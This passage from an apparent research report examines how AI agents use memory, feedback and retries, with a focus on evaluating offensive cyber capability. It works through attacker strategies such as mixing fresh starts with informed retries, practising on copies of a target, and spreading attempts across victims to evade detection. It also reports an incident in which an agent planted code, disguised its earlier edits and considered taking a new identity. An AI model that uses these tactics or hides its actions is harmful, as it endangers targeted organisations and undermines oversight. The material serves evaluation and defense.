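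The summaries help explain why. All 24 attributed the failure to execution or to missing observations, such as a click that hadn't registered. None mentioned that the free holes had run out. Fifteen included instructions to continue the failed plan, and none proposed a different one. These flaws were partly due to the model's history, which often stopped before the final screen of the lost game.

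A correct diagnosis helped the agent recover from a lost game, but the agent then played no better. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 24 lost boards, it got back to a playable board in 8 cases. When they told it that the board was beyond saving, but not how to avoid losing again, it did so in 23. Of 45 runs that recovered after a hint of this kind, 34 reached another dead end within five minutes, and none completed the level.

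An agent can still succeed after failing the same way several times. On a harder level of the same game, GPT-6 Astra, which could also write code, hit a dead end five times without freeing a single board. It cleared the level on its eighth attempt, while a human player needed three attempts.

### Less thinking and repeated answers

An agent can also get stuck because it puts less work into later attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compares independent answers with sequential ones, where the model answers again after seeing either its latest answer or all its earlier ones. The researchers used 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 167 programming problems. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller open models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They finished the work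 before September 2025, so all of these models are old by now.

Independent answers did better than sequential ones on both sets of problems. On the programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 62 percent of the time with a single answer, and at least one of eight independent answers was right 78 percent of the time. When it answered in sequence and could see all its earlier answers, its accuracy stayed flat over the eight rounds.

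Part of this gap arises because the comparison uses the best of eight independent answers but only the latest answer in a sequence. Gu and colleagues therefore also scored each sequence by its best answer, and independent answers still did better. This second comparison is more relevant to an attacker, who can usually tell which attempt worked.

To test whether longer prompts caused the gap, they then put up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated code in front of each programming problem. The accuracy of single answers stayed between 61 and 63 percent, so length alone doesn't explain the gap.

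The remaining explanation was that the model explored less once it had seen its earlier answers, and several measurements support this. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could see all its earlier answers, its reasoning shrank to under 2,000 tokens on average by the later rounds. Its programs were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.97 out of 1 when written in sequence, compared with 0.88 when written independently. In one case, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro kept getting the same error message and submitted the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth answers.

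The researchers found attention patterns typical of copying in Qwen3-14B, in which the model attends to matching stretches of earlier text as it writes. The patterns appeared whether the earlier answers were right or wrong.

Much of this evidence comes from sequences in which nobody told the model that it was wrong. The prompt was often just "Please re-answer", which gives a model that is confident in its answer little reason to change it. In a failure-informed retry, by contrast, the model is told that the last attempt failed. On the programming problems, some sequences included error messages from a few example tests, and independent answers still did better. When the model got error messages from every test, including those normally hidden from it, sequential answers caught up with independent ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, but not for one with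 7 billion.

How much memory helped Gemini 2.5 Flash also depended on how many more answers it could give. Seeing its earlier answers helped when it could give only one more, but when it could give several and keep the best, it did better starting fresh each time. A test that allows a single retry can therefore make memory look more useful than it would be over many retries.

### Errors that outlast the lesson

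A mistaken lesson can do damage even after someone deletes it. An agent may write down a wrong rule, follow it on a later task, and then draw a new lesson with the same error from the record of that task. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this *error reproduction* and distinguishes it from *propagation*, in which the agent rereads the original rule. Deleting the rule stops propagation, but the agent can still learn the error from records of the runs the rule influenced.

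One study tested several kinds of memory with three open models on text simulations of household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. The agent built up its memory over ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and then attempted new tasks without adding to it.

| What the agent kept | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Lessons from past runs | 49.0% |
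| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records only, with temporary lessons written for a task when useful | 59.9% |

On average, every kind of memory in the table beat having none, despite the paper's title. But adding stored lessons to the records lowered the average by about 4 points. The weakest model, Llama-4-Scout, had the largest drop. On the science tasks, it succeeded 9.4 percent of the time without memory, 20.0 percent with records and 7.2 percent with records and lessons. On the household tasks, the rule-keeping method ExpeL lowered its success rate from 29.3 percent to 7.2 percent.

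A more direct comparison varied only whether the agent discarded a lesson after using it or stored it for later tasks. The agent did better when it discarded the lesson in all four combinations of model and benchmark, by 3 to 28 points.

This shows that stored lessons can do harm, but not that errors in them carry over into new lessons. To check for this, Wang and colleagues flagged lessons that went with lower success on the tasks where the agent used them. In most of six settings, new lessons from runs that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But a lesson may be flagged just because the agent used it on hard tasks, and the agent may use the resulting lessons on hard tasks too. The paper also gives no group sizes for this comparison, so the result is only suggestive.

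To test wrong lessons directly, another experiment had GPT-5.5 write pairs of rules, one correct and one wrong, for 30 tasks that involved using various apps. Another model succeeded 23 percent of the time without rules, 40 percent with the correct ones and 20 percent with the wrong ones. The drop from 23 to 20 percent is about one task, so the wrong rules did little immediate damage.

In all these experiments, agents used lessons from one task on different tasks. An attacker's agent would apply a lesson to the target it came from, so it would be less likely to misapply it. But if the lesson wrongly rules out the only approach that works, every later attempt could fail. The remedy from the table would work here too, with the operator keeping the transcripts and having the agent write new lessons before each attempt.

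### When informed retries pull ahead

Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *ReAPO*, found that informed retries did better than independent attempts on the same AIME 2025 problems that Gu and colleagues had used. They used a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and compared independent answers with half as many fresh starts, each followed by one retry if it failed. The retry prompt contained the failed answer, a statement that the answer was wrong, and an instruction to try something else.

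With only a few answers per problem, independent attempts did slightly better than informed retries. With many, informed retries needed about 1.7 times fewer answers to reach the same success rate, so roughly 1,200 informed retries matched 2,048 independent attempts. A likely reason is that the model keeps making the same mistake on problems still unsolved after hundreds of answers, so pushing it in another direction helps more on those problems.

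This seems to contradict the finding that earlier answers helped Gemini 2.5 Flash when it gave one more answer but not when it gave several, but the set-ups differ. In *ReAPO*, a failed answer could influence only one later answer before the model started fresh, so the informed condition already combined learning from failure with independent attempts.

Training can also reduce repetition. Dao and colleagues trained models by letting them retry after each failure and rewarding every correct answer, including correct retries. Early in training, the share of retries that exactly repeated the failed answer fell to nearly zero for a model with 4 billion parameters, but fell less for a smaller one. Attackers who have a model's weights could train it in the same way, and developers may do so for reasons unrelated to attacks.

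Informed retries can also outperform independent attempts when both get the same number of tokens. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, gave models five optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through 100 cities or packing 26 circles into a square. Each solution got a score, so the model could improve on earlier ones. They tried 12 sequential designs, which differed in how earlier solutions were chosen to show the model and in the instructions for using them.

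On every problem, several of these designs beat independent attempts and others lost to them. The best design varied with the problem and the model. Sequential designs usually won on the route problem, while independent attempts usually won on the circle problem. Someone who tried only one design could easily have concluded that learning from earlier attempts doesn't work.

The solutions in the sequential runs also grew more alike as the run went on, and were less varied than independent ones throughout. Rejecting any solution too similar to those the system had already kept generally made the solutions more varied but not better, and with one setting the average best route lengthened from 1,719 to 1,777.

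Diversity is therefore useful when an agent needs to abandon a bad approach, but an agent that has settled on a good one should stay with it. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that the quality of a run's first 15 solutions predicted how well the run ended.

### Mixing fresh starts with informed retries

The proposed remedy was to spend part of the budget on independent solutions until these stopped improving, then pass up to 15 of the best to a sequential design. Averaged over the 12 designs, this beat both purely independent and purely sequential runs on all five problems with the same total budget. Three existing discovery systems also improved by 2 to 21 percent when they started from the best independent solution.

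This method needs a score that shows which failures came closest. An attacker may have a similar measure if the attack has stages, since an attempt that got into the network is a better starting point than one that didn't. If every failure looks the same, the attacker can still combine learning from failure with independent attempts by starting over after every few retries.

Suppose an agent chooses a plan at each fresh start and keeps to it for as long as it has notes from earlier attempts. The plan is sound 20 percent of the time. With a sound plan, the first attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and each informed retry has a 30 percent chance. With an unsound plan, every attempt fails. The attacker can divide 20 attempts in several ways:

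| Fresh starts | Informed retries after each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 54% |
| 5 | 3 | 52% |
| 2 | 9 | 35% |
| 1 | 19 | 20% |

A single series of retries can succeed at most 20 percent of the time, because four times in five the agent has committed to a plan that can't work. Twenty fresh starts keep the agent from getting stuck with one plan, but they don't let it use what it learned. Combining retries with either five or ten fresh starts works better than both of these approaches, so the attacker doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

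Some experimental evidence supports this. In the household tasks Bai and colleagues used, the agent that saw its reflections on only some retries did better than the agents that always or never saw them. Dao and colleagues also cite SCoRe, an earlier method for which a mix of independent and sequential answers could beat the same number of purely independent answers.

Retrying without memory helps only if the agent tries a different approach. In Bolt Unscrew, 12 of the 18 follow-up retries without memory went straight back to the approach that had already failed. To get more varied attempts, an attacker could raise the temperature, change the prompt or switch to another model.

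Evidence that notes from failed attempts hurt a model on average only weakly supports a claim that the model can't carry out an attack. The average covers many tasks and often a single memory design, while an attacker needs only one approach that works on one target. An attacker who can't predict which approach will work can divide the attempts among several, although some targets don't allow enough attempts for this.

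## Feedback, resettable targets and the risk of detection

Mixing fresh starts with informed retries helps an attacker only if the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, the target allows another attempt, and the consequences of a failed attempt are not too severe. These conditions depend mostly on factors outside the agent, so a success rate measured in a laboratory may not hold against a real target.

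### Telling success from failure

A campaign can stop at its first success only if a verifier recognises it, and the verifier has to be more accurate when successes are rarer. Suppose 1 percent of attempts succeed, and the verifier accepts every success and 1 percent of failures. About half of the results it accepts will be failures. If 10 percent of attempts succeeded, about 92 percent of the accepted results would be real successes.

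Agents often misjudge whether they have succeeded. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, three models from 2025 attacked ten practice websites with flaws modelled on real incidents. Each site contained a hidden flag, and finding it was a clear sign of success. Without such a sign, the agents tended to report false positives and exaggerate minor findings.

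Even a captured flag doesn't show how the agent got it. One agent, after failing to break into a website, found the flag in a database that the testers had left exposed by mistake. A real attacker would welcome the shortcut, but an evaluator who counted that run as a success would overstate the agent's ability to attack the website.

Defenders can also corrupt the feedback. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes Cloak Honey Trap, a defence that plants deceptive prompts and misleading files for attacking agents. The agents follow false leads, waste their token budgets and report wrong findings to their operators. If an agent keeps notes between attempts, a false lead could mislead its later attempts too.

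### What a correctness signal adds

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much agents benefit from learning whether their answers are right. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, each attempted every task in five benchmarks ten times. An agent could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each answer, a prompt invited it to refine that answer or try a substantially different approach.

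In half of the runs, the agent received only the message "Your answer has been saved". In the other half, it learned whether its answer was correct or, on the one benchmark with partial credit, how many points it had earned. Runs with this feedback ended at the first fully correct answer. Runs of either kind also ended if the agent used up its token budget or kept submitting essentially the same answer.

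| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback (points) | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Resubmitting helped on every benchmark, but feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of runs with a correct answer rose from about 24 percent at the first submission to about 50 percent. It took 13 submissions to achieve most of that gain, compared with three to achieve most of the gain on FrontierMath.

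These figures understate the value of a verifier. A run without feedback counted as a success if any of its answers was right, but a person with no verifier would have no way to choose between the answers. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in those runs, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

The largest gain, though, came on Humanity's Last Exam, where the feedback came from an answer key. A real user would have no such signal, since anyone with the key wouldn't need the model. McFadyen and colleagues consider this kind of feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running a program. Many cyberattacks have such a check. Someone following a model's advice on a laboratory procedure may have to carry it out to learn whether it works, which makes each attempt slow and expensive.

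Another model compared the answers with the key, so its mistakes could also have inflated the results over many submissions. McFadyen and colleagues checked a sample with two stronger models and found that the grader had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, grading errors would raise the success rate over ten attempts by at most half a percentage point.

### One long run or ten short ones

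McFadyen and colleagues also used their data to compare one run with the whole token budget to ten independent runs with a tenth of it each. On Humanity's Last Exam, the single run solved 41.7 percent of tasks, and at least one of the ten short runs solved 60.6 percent. On FrontierMath, the figures were 62.5 and 65.3 percent, a difference of about a third of a task, because the test used only 12 problems.

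Short runs work well on questions that need little exploration, since each one can still reach an answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs overtook a single run at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, they did so only at 9 to 10 million tokens, or close to a million per run.

Restarts helped newer models less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Six models are too few to establish a trend, and newer models have less room to improve because they solve more tasks without restarts. But if the pattern holds, evaluators who split their budget into many short runs will increasingly underestimate new models on long tasks.

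This experiment tests persistence within one run, not memory across sessions, because no agent received notes from an earlier run. Within a run, the agent could see its earlier submissions, or a summary of them once the text grew long, and its files stayed in place on tasks with tools. A long run gives the agent more time to work on its first answer, so the advantage of long runs can't all come from learning from failure.

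The results suggest that telling an agent only that its answer was wrong is useful if the agent knows what it has already tried. In the study of Python bugs, a failure notice without any record of the failed attempt made no significant difference. A retry may therefore need both the notice and the record, although no experiment here varied the two together.

### Targets that can be tried again

Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or duplicate from targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker can take apart a downloaded program as often as necessary, and can guess indefinitely at a stolen file of scrambled passwords without anyone noticing. A live website may instead lock an account, block an address or start logging activity more closely.

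Wei and colleagues call targets that cannot be reset "stateful". McFadyen and colleagues use the same word for benchmarks in which files and other changes persist from one action to the next within a run. Terminal-Bench is stateful in McFadyen's sense but not in Wei's, because an evaluator can restore its starting state at any time. To avoid confusion, this report calls a target *resettable* if it can be returned to its starting state, or copied, so that failed attempts leave no trace on it.

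Wei and colleagues' limit of one attempt at a target that can't be reset is too strict for many real targets, where an attacker can fail several times before anything happens. A target that keeps traces of failure may also keep the attacker's progress, such as a stolen password that still works or a hidden way back in. As in the five-stage example, that progress can help a great deal on a long task. Resetting the target would remove both the traces and the progress, unless the attacker had saved a copy partway through.

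Evaluators can also fail to reset everything. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs in July 2026 in which agents had open access to the internet. One agent posted public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. The runs were meant to be separate, but restoring the simulated network between them would not have removed material stored elsewhere, so some later attempts were not independent.

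### The price of a failed attempt

Consider again the agent that starts with a 1 percent chance of success and whose odds grow by a quarter after each failure. Suppose it again gets 20 attempts, but each failure now has a 10 percent chance of ending the campaign, because a defender notices and shuts the attacker out. If each attempt's chance of success is hₖ, the campaign's chance is the sum, over all 20 attempts, of

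0.9^(k − 1) × (1 − h₁) … (1 − hₖ₋₁) × hₖ

The first factor is the chance that the defender missed every failure before attempt *k*. The rest is the chance that attempt *k* is the first to succeed.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Success within 20 attempts, no learning | Success within 20 attempts, with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 95% |
| 2% | 15% | 75% |
| 5% | 12% | 53% |
| 10% | 8% | 31% |
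| 15% | 6% | 19% |
| 25% | 4% | 8% |

A 10 percent risk of detection cuts the learning agent's chance of success from 95 to 31 percent. The agent loses a larger share of its chance than one that learns nothing, because its later attempts are the most likely to succeed. Without detection, about 67 of the 95 percentage points come after the tenth attempt, but at a 10 percent risk only 35 percent of campaigns would get through ten failures undetected. Learning still helps at every level of risk in the table, multiplying the chance of success by about five with no detection, nearly four at 10 percent and about two at 25 percent.

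An evaluator who runs the agent afresh on an undefended target and then applies the independence formula would predict 18 percent in every row. That is too low for a learning attacker who faces a 10 percent risk of detection and too high for one who faces 25 percent. At a risk of about 15 percent, the effects of leaving out learning and detection happen to cancel.

The attacker could also launch all 20 attempts at once, before the defender can react. The attacker could not then use one failure to improve the next attempt, so the chance of success would be 18 percent. This is worse than making one attempt at a time and learning from each failure when the risk of detection is 10 percent, but better when the risk is 25 percent.

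How likely a failure is to raise an alarm depends on the attack. Wiz Research and Irregular built websites for agents to attack, and agents succeeded on three of them in 30 to 60 percent of runs. Wiz Research and Irregular reason that four or five runs would probably be enough to succeed and too few to set off alarms. At a 30 percent success rate, five independent runs have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. But nobody measured whether the runs would set off alarms, and even one run can generate a lot of activity. In a separate investigation of a real server, an agent took about 500 actions in an hour without finding the way in.

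Detection also may not end a campaign. In the AISI incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. When someone publicly challenged its contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. An attacker who loses only an account can continue, although the defenders may be more watchful.

The company that hosts the model may notice a campaign even if the target doesn't. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the company's safeguards have become better at handling context from several conversations. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware avoids this monitoring.

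### Defenders who respond

Most tests of attacking agents don't include a defender. AISI says its cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attacks, have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra still compromised it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

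Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a per-attempt success rate of at least about 78 percent, by the same reasoning that gives an upper bound after a run of failures. Retries add little at that rate. But the model's cyber safeguards were off, a setup error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching. For a model this capable, the larger uncertainty is what a defender would do during the first attempt.

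In *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026), one language model attacked a Windows server, a second acted as the defender and read the server's activity logs for signs of intrusion, and a third judged each round. The attacker had 8 to 12 rounds, depending on the scenario. It reached its goal 79 percent of the time overall, and less often as the defender grew stronger.

The strongest defender had a record of its past detections and information about the attacker's usual methods. The weaker versions had neither, and the weakest also had to read logs cluttered with normal activity. It is therefore unclear how much the record of past detections contributed.

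Getting caught also had unusually mild consequences. The attacker lost the round but could continue the campaign, and it learned what had given it away. A real defender would rarely explain this, so the attacker's success rate is probably higher than it would be against a similar defender in practice.

A defender who also learns from each failed attempt can cancel much of the benefit an attacker gets from learning. Suppose that a single detection ends the campaign, and that the risk of detection starts at 10 percent and its odds also grow by a quarter after each failure. The learning attacker's chance of success within 20 attempts then falls from 31 to 11 percent, while the chance for an attacker who learns nothing falls from 8 to 5 percent.

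Defenders can also learn without putting anything valuable at risk. IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* proposes decoy systems that attract autonomous attackers and record how they work. Each failed attack on a decoy helps defenders protect the real target, and the notes the agent keeps from it may be wrong.

### Practising on a copy

An attacker can avoid most of the risk of detection by practising on a copy of the target. Wei and colleagues describe attackers who first gather information about a target, then imitate its behaviour so they can practise offline. They can make as many attempts on the copy as their resources allow, even though the live target may allow only one.

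In the example, the learning agent has a 95 percent chance of breaking into a perfect copy of the target within 20 attempts, because nobody there can shut it out. It then tries the working attack once on the real target. If such attacks work on the real target half the time, the overall chance of success is about 47 percent, compared with 31 percent for learning on the real target at a 10 percent risk of detection. Practicing on the copy gives the better chance as long as the attack works on the real target more than about a third of the time.

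Some targets are easy to copy. Anyone can get the open-source program or buy the router that a company uses, and Irregular already tests models on real software and hardware. A company's passwords, settings and monitoring are much harder to reproduce. An agent that has practised on the right software may still fail because the company configured it differently, or it may succeed but set off an alarm that the copy didn't have.

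Practice on targets that are only similar can also help. Wei and colleagues trained their model on 33 of its own successful runs at practice challenges, and it then did better on new challenges from the same competition. Training it for longer made its solutions less varied and lowered its success over many attempts. That loss matters less to an attacker who gets only one attempt.

Defenders use copies for the same reason. AISI spent two weeks having models search a staging version of its research platform for misconfigurations, and found and fixed several real problems. An attack that works on an older copy will fail if defenders fix the flaw in the real system before the attacker uses it.

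### Carrying lessons between victims

An attacker who doesn't care which target they break into can spread the failures across many targets. Suppose the agent makes one attempt at each of 20 equally difficult companies, and no company learns of the attempts on the others. Each company sees at most one failure, so the agent never has to retry a company that may have detected it. If everything the agent learns from a failure also applies at the next company, its chance of breaking into at least one is 95 percent, the same as without detection.

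Lessons from one company will usually help less at the next. If each failure raises the odds by only 10 percent instead of 25 percent, moving on gives a 43 percent chance of success, still higher than the 31 percent from staying with one victim at a 10 percent risk of detection. If each failure raises the odds by 5 percent, the chance from moving on is 28 percent, slightly worse than staying.

There is little evidence yet on how well such lessons carry over from one target to another. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes CurriculumPT, an attacking agent that moves from easier to harder targets and reuses stored experience. The espionage operation that Anthropic reported targeted roughly 30 organisations, according to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*. The attackers could have applied lessons from one target to another, but the number of targets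 isn't evidence that they did.

Victims can remove the advantage by sharing what they see. If one company's alert leads the others to block the same attacker, 20 separate targets become equivalent to a single target whose defenders remember every failure. With a 10 percent chance that each failure triggers such an alert, the attacker's chance falls back to 31 percent even if every lesson carries over. IAPS proposes a common standard for reporting alerts about attacking agents. The reports would have to reach other companies before the agent does, and the fastest intrusion in AISI's test took less than six hours.

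## Measuring success over a series of linked attempts

Several examples so far are based on the assumption that each failure raises an agent's odds of success by a quarter. To find the real figure, an evaluator has to let an agent fail, keep its notes and try again, then repeat the whole series many times. The analysis also has to differ from the one used for independent attempts, because earlier attempts in a series affect later ones.

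### Counting campaigns instead of attempts

The standard pass@*k* estimator draws from the runs at random, which makes sense only if they are interchangeable. When an agent remembers earlier attempts, the fifth may have succeeded because of notes from the first four, so a draw that includes the fifth without the others counts a success that might not have happened without them. If an agent fails four times and then succeeds, the estimator gives a pass@1 of 20 percent, even if a fresh attempt almost never works.

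*QuasiMoTTo* (2026), which samples a model's answers in a coordinated way instead of independently, has the same problem and derives replacement estimators. These estimators rely on the known mathematical structure of its sampling method, and attempts linked by notes have no such structure.

The simplest solution is to count whole campaigns. The share that have succeeded by attempt *k* is an unbiased estimate of cumulative success. Wei and colleagues scored their refined prompts this way. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) made it a general measure in *Seq@K*. Seq@K is a model's average chance, across a set of tasks, of succeeding within *K* attempts when it gets feedback after each failure. They stress that a score is meaningful only alongside the kind of feedback, the prompt and the limit on attempts.

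### Forty campaigns of up to five attempts

Suppose an evaluator runs 40 campaigns, each on a different task. A campaign ends at its first success or after five attempts.

| Attempt | Campaigns still running | Successes | Conditional success rate | Cumulative success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 38 | 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 20% |
| 4 | 32 | 6 | 19% | 35% |
| 5 | 26 | 5 | 19% | 47.5% |

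Nineteen of the 40 campaigns (47.5 percent) succeed. An evaluator who had run only the first attempts would have measured a 5 percent success rate and, using the formula for independent attempts, forecast that 23 percent of campaigns would succeed. Pooling all 172 attempts gives a success rate of 11 percent, which is higher than the rate for first attempts and lower than the rate for fifth attempts.

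The gap between 23 and 47.5 percent doesn't prove that the agent learned, because the 23 percent forecast is based on only two successes in 40 first attempts. That result is compatible with a true first-attempt rate from 0.6 to 17 percent, so the forecast could be anything from 3 to 60 percent. The campaigns measure five-attempt success directly and narrow it to about 33 to 63 percent. The rise in the success rate across the rows is better evidence of learning, since a constant rate of 11 percent would produce a trend this steep less than 2 percent of the time.

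Some campaigns will end early because of a server fault or a similar accident. The evaluator can count such a campaign in every row it completed and leave it out of later ones, then multiply the conditional rates together as before. This is standard in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event occurs. It works only if the interruptions are unrelated to the agent's chance of success. If the evaluator stops campaigns that look hopeless, the later rates will be too high.

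*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies survival analysis to the step at which an agent ends an episode. It models the log-odds of ending at each step as a baseline for that step plus an effect for each model and experimental condition. An evaluator could apply the same analysis to campaigns by replacing the step with the attempt number and including memory as one of the conditions.

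### When the remaining tasks are harder

A rising conditional success rate suggests learning, but a flat or falling one doesn't rule it out, because the tasks still unsolved are harder. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, gives a formula for how fast the average success rate falls when the agent learns nothing:

next rate = current rate − variance / (1 − current rate)

Here, the variance means how much success rates vary among the tasks still unsolved. If half the tasks have a 90 percent success rate and half have a 10 percent success rate, the average is 50 percent and the variance is 0.16. On the second attempt, the average success rate drops to 18 percent, because nine in ten of the remaining tasks are the ones with a 10 percent success rate.

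Huang also calculated the curve for a real coding agent, using four independent runs at each of 500 software bugs. The agent fixed 59.7 percent of the bugs within one attempt, 66.1 percent within two, 68.5 percent within three and 70.0 percent within four. Its conditional success rate therefore fell from 60 percent to 16, then 7, then 5 percent, although the agent had not changed. An agent with memory that stayed at 16 percent on each of the last three attempts would have fixed 76 percent of the bugs, even though its flat rate would have looked like a failure to learn.

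To separate learning from the changing mix of tasks, the evaluator needs a *control arm*, a second group of campaigns on the same tasks in which every attempt starts fresh. The evaluator should compare the two groups on cumulative success, because comparing conditional rates attempt by attempt can mislead even with a control arm. For example, suppose that half the tasks are impossible and half have a 20 percent success rate, as in the earlier set, and that memory doubles that rate to 40 percent from the second attempt on.

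| Attempt | Conditional rate, fresh | Conditional rate, with memory | Cumulative success, fresh | Cumulative success, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 18% | 26% |
| 3 | 8% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 4 | 7% | 9% | 30% | 41% |
| 5 | 6% | 6% | 34% | 45% |
| 6 | 5% | 4% | 37% | 47% |

By the sixth attempt, the agent with memory has the lower conditional success rate, even though memory still doubles its chance on every task it can solve. It has already solved most of the solvable tasks, so nearly all its remaining tasks are impossible. Its cumulative success rate stays higher throughout.

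Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when tasks are mixed together, a curve of agents' success against task length can suggest that the risk of failure falls during a task, even if that risk is constant or rising on each one. Several analysts had concluded from such curves that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Distinguishing a truly falling risk from the effect of mixing tasks requires repeated runs of the same task and certain assumptions, mainly that the runs are independent once the task is fixed.

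Two of Zhao's warnings also apply to campaigns. Runs launched together may share a fault that makes them look more alike than they should, and evaluators shouldn't discard tasks after seeing which ones agents solved. In one of Zhao's calculations, dropping the tasks that every model or no model solved raised an estimate from 1, the true value, to 1.69.

### Setting up the comparison

A good test compares at least three conditions on the same tasks. In the first, the agent retries from scratch. In the second, it learns only that an earlier attempt failed, as in the study of Python bugs. In the third, it gets its notes or the record of the failed attempts.

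The fresh arm shows how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. In the study of Python bugs, retries with a transcript fixed 39 percent of failures, but plain retries fixed about three-quarters as many. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) found a much larger difference with three open models on long tasks. A second attempt succeeded after 2 to 3 percent of failures without memory and after 22 to 40 percent with helpful memory. Without the fresh arm, the 39 percent in the first study and the highest rate of 40 percent in the second would have looked like the same finding.

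Evaluators should test retries with memory and plain retries in the same experiment, because the success rate of plain retries can vary between experiments. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, plain retries by the larger model fixed 43.5 percent of 85 failures in one experiment and 48 percent of the same failures in a later one. Using the earlier result as the control for the later experiment would have made the benefit of memory look about 4 percentage points larger.

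Each arm should get the same total number of tokens, including those the agent uses to write and read notes. Fresh attempts usually use fewer tokens, so the arm that makes them will get more attempts. Recording how many tokens each campaign had used when it succeeded lets the evaluator compare the arms at any token budget.

The agent's notes carry over within a campaign, but the evaluator has to wipe them between campaigns, along with files, accounts and anything else the agent left behind, to keep the campaigns independent. Each reset is worth checking. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of memory in robot-control models, compared fingerprints of the starting state for 1,976 pairs of first and second attempts and found that every pair matched. It also calculated that a single blind guess at which of three cubes to touch would succeed 33.3 percent of the time. With no memory carried over,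 a robot that had to remember the right cube succeeded hardly more often, at 34.0 percent.

The evaluator also has to check that the notes don't contain the answer. The study of Python bugs excluded six tasks because the bug report included part of the fix. Feedback can leak answers too. In one test, Yen and colleagues required answers to meet a list of criteria that the model couldn't see, and measured how many of the initially missed criteria it met on a later attempt.

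| What the model received after a failure | Missed criteria later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a notice of failure | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that hadn't seen the criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

The whole benefit came from feedback based on the hidden criteria, which most real users wouldn't have. But an agent should be allowed to keep information it finds for itself, such as a password it discovered on its second attempt, because an attacker's agent could find and keep it too. A stolen flag is less clear-cut, since an agent that copies one from its notes hasn't shown that it can repeat the attack. Changing the flag before every attempt solves this.

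### How many tasks and how many attempts

Campaigns on the same task tend to end the same way, so they provide less information than campaigns on different tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, in which 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed. The expected figure would have been about 60 percent if the runs had been independent.

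Correlation between campaigns on the same task can greatly reduce the information they provide. In the study of Python bugs, the correlation between retries of the same failure was 0.4. If campaigns were as strongly correlated, five campaigns on each of eight tasks would provide about as much information about the average task as 15 campaigns on 15 different tasks. Treating them as 40 separate results would make the margins of error far too narrow. Yen and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole tasks, with all their results, when they calculate margins of error.

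Detecting a modest benefit takes many tasks. The Python study estimates that 106 to 210 tasks with failures would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 7-point gain from memory in a single retry, and that a 10-point gain would need 52 to 103. The study had 52 such tasks. Adding more retries of the same failures would help less than adding tasks. But to test a claim that an agent cannot do a particular task, an evaluator needs repeated campaigns on that task.

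Each campaign should also be long enough to show whether the agent learns. Someone who stopped the 40 campaigns after two attempts would have seen a 5 percent success rate on each and concluded that the agent learned nothing. Wei and colleagues advise continuing until success levels off and ask evaluators to show that it has. McFadyen and colleagues test for this by converting the gain from the final doubling of the budget into a rate per tenfold increase, and they call growth weak if that rate is below 1 percentage point. In the 40 campaigns, cumulative success rose from 10 percent after two attempts to 35 percent after four, equivalent to 83 points per tenfold increase, so it was far from leveling off.

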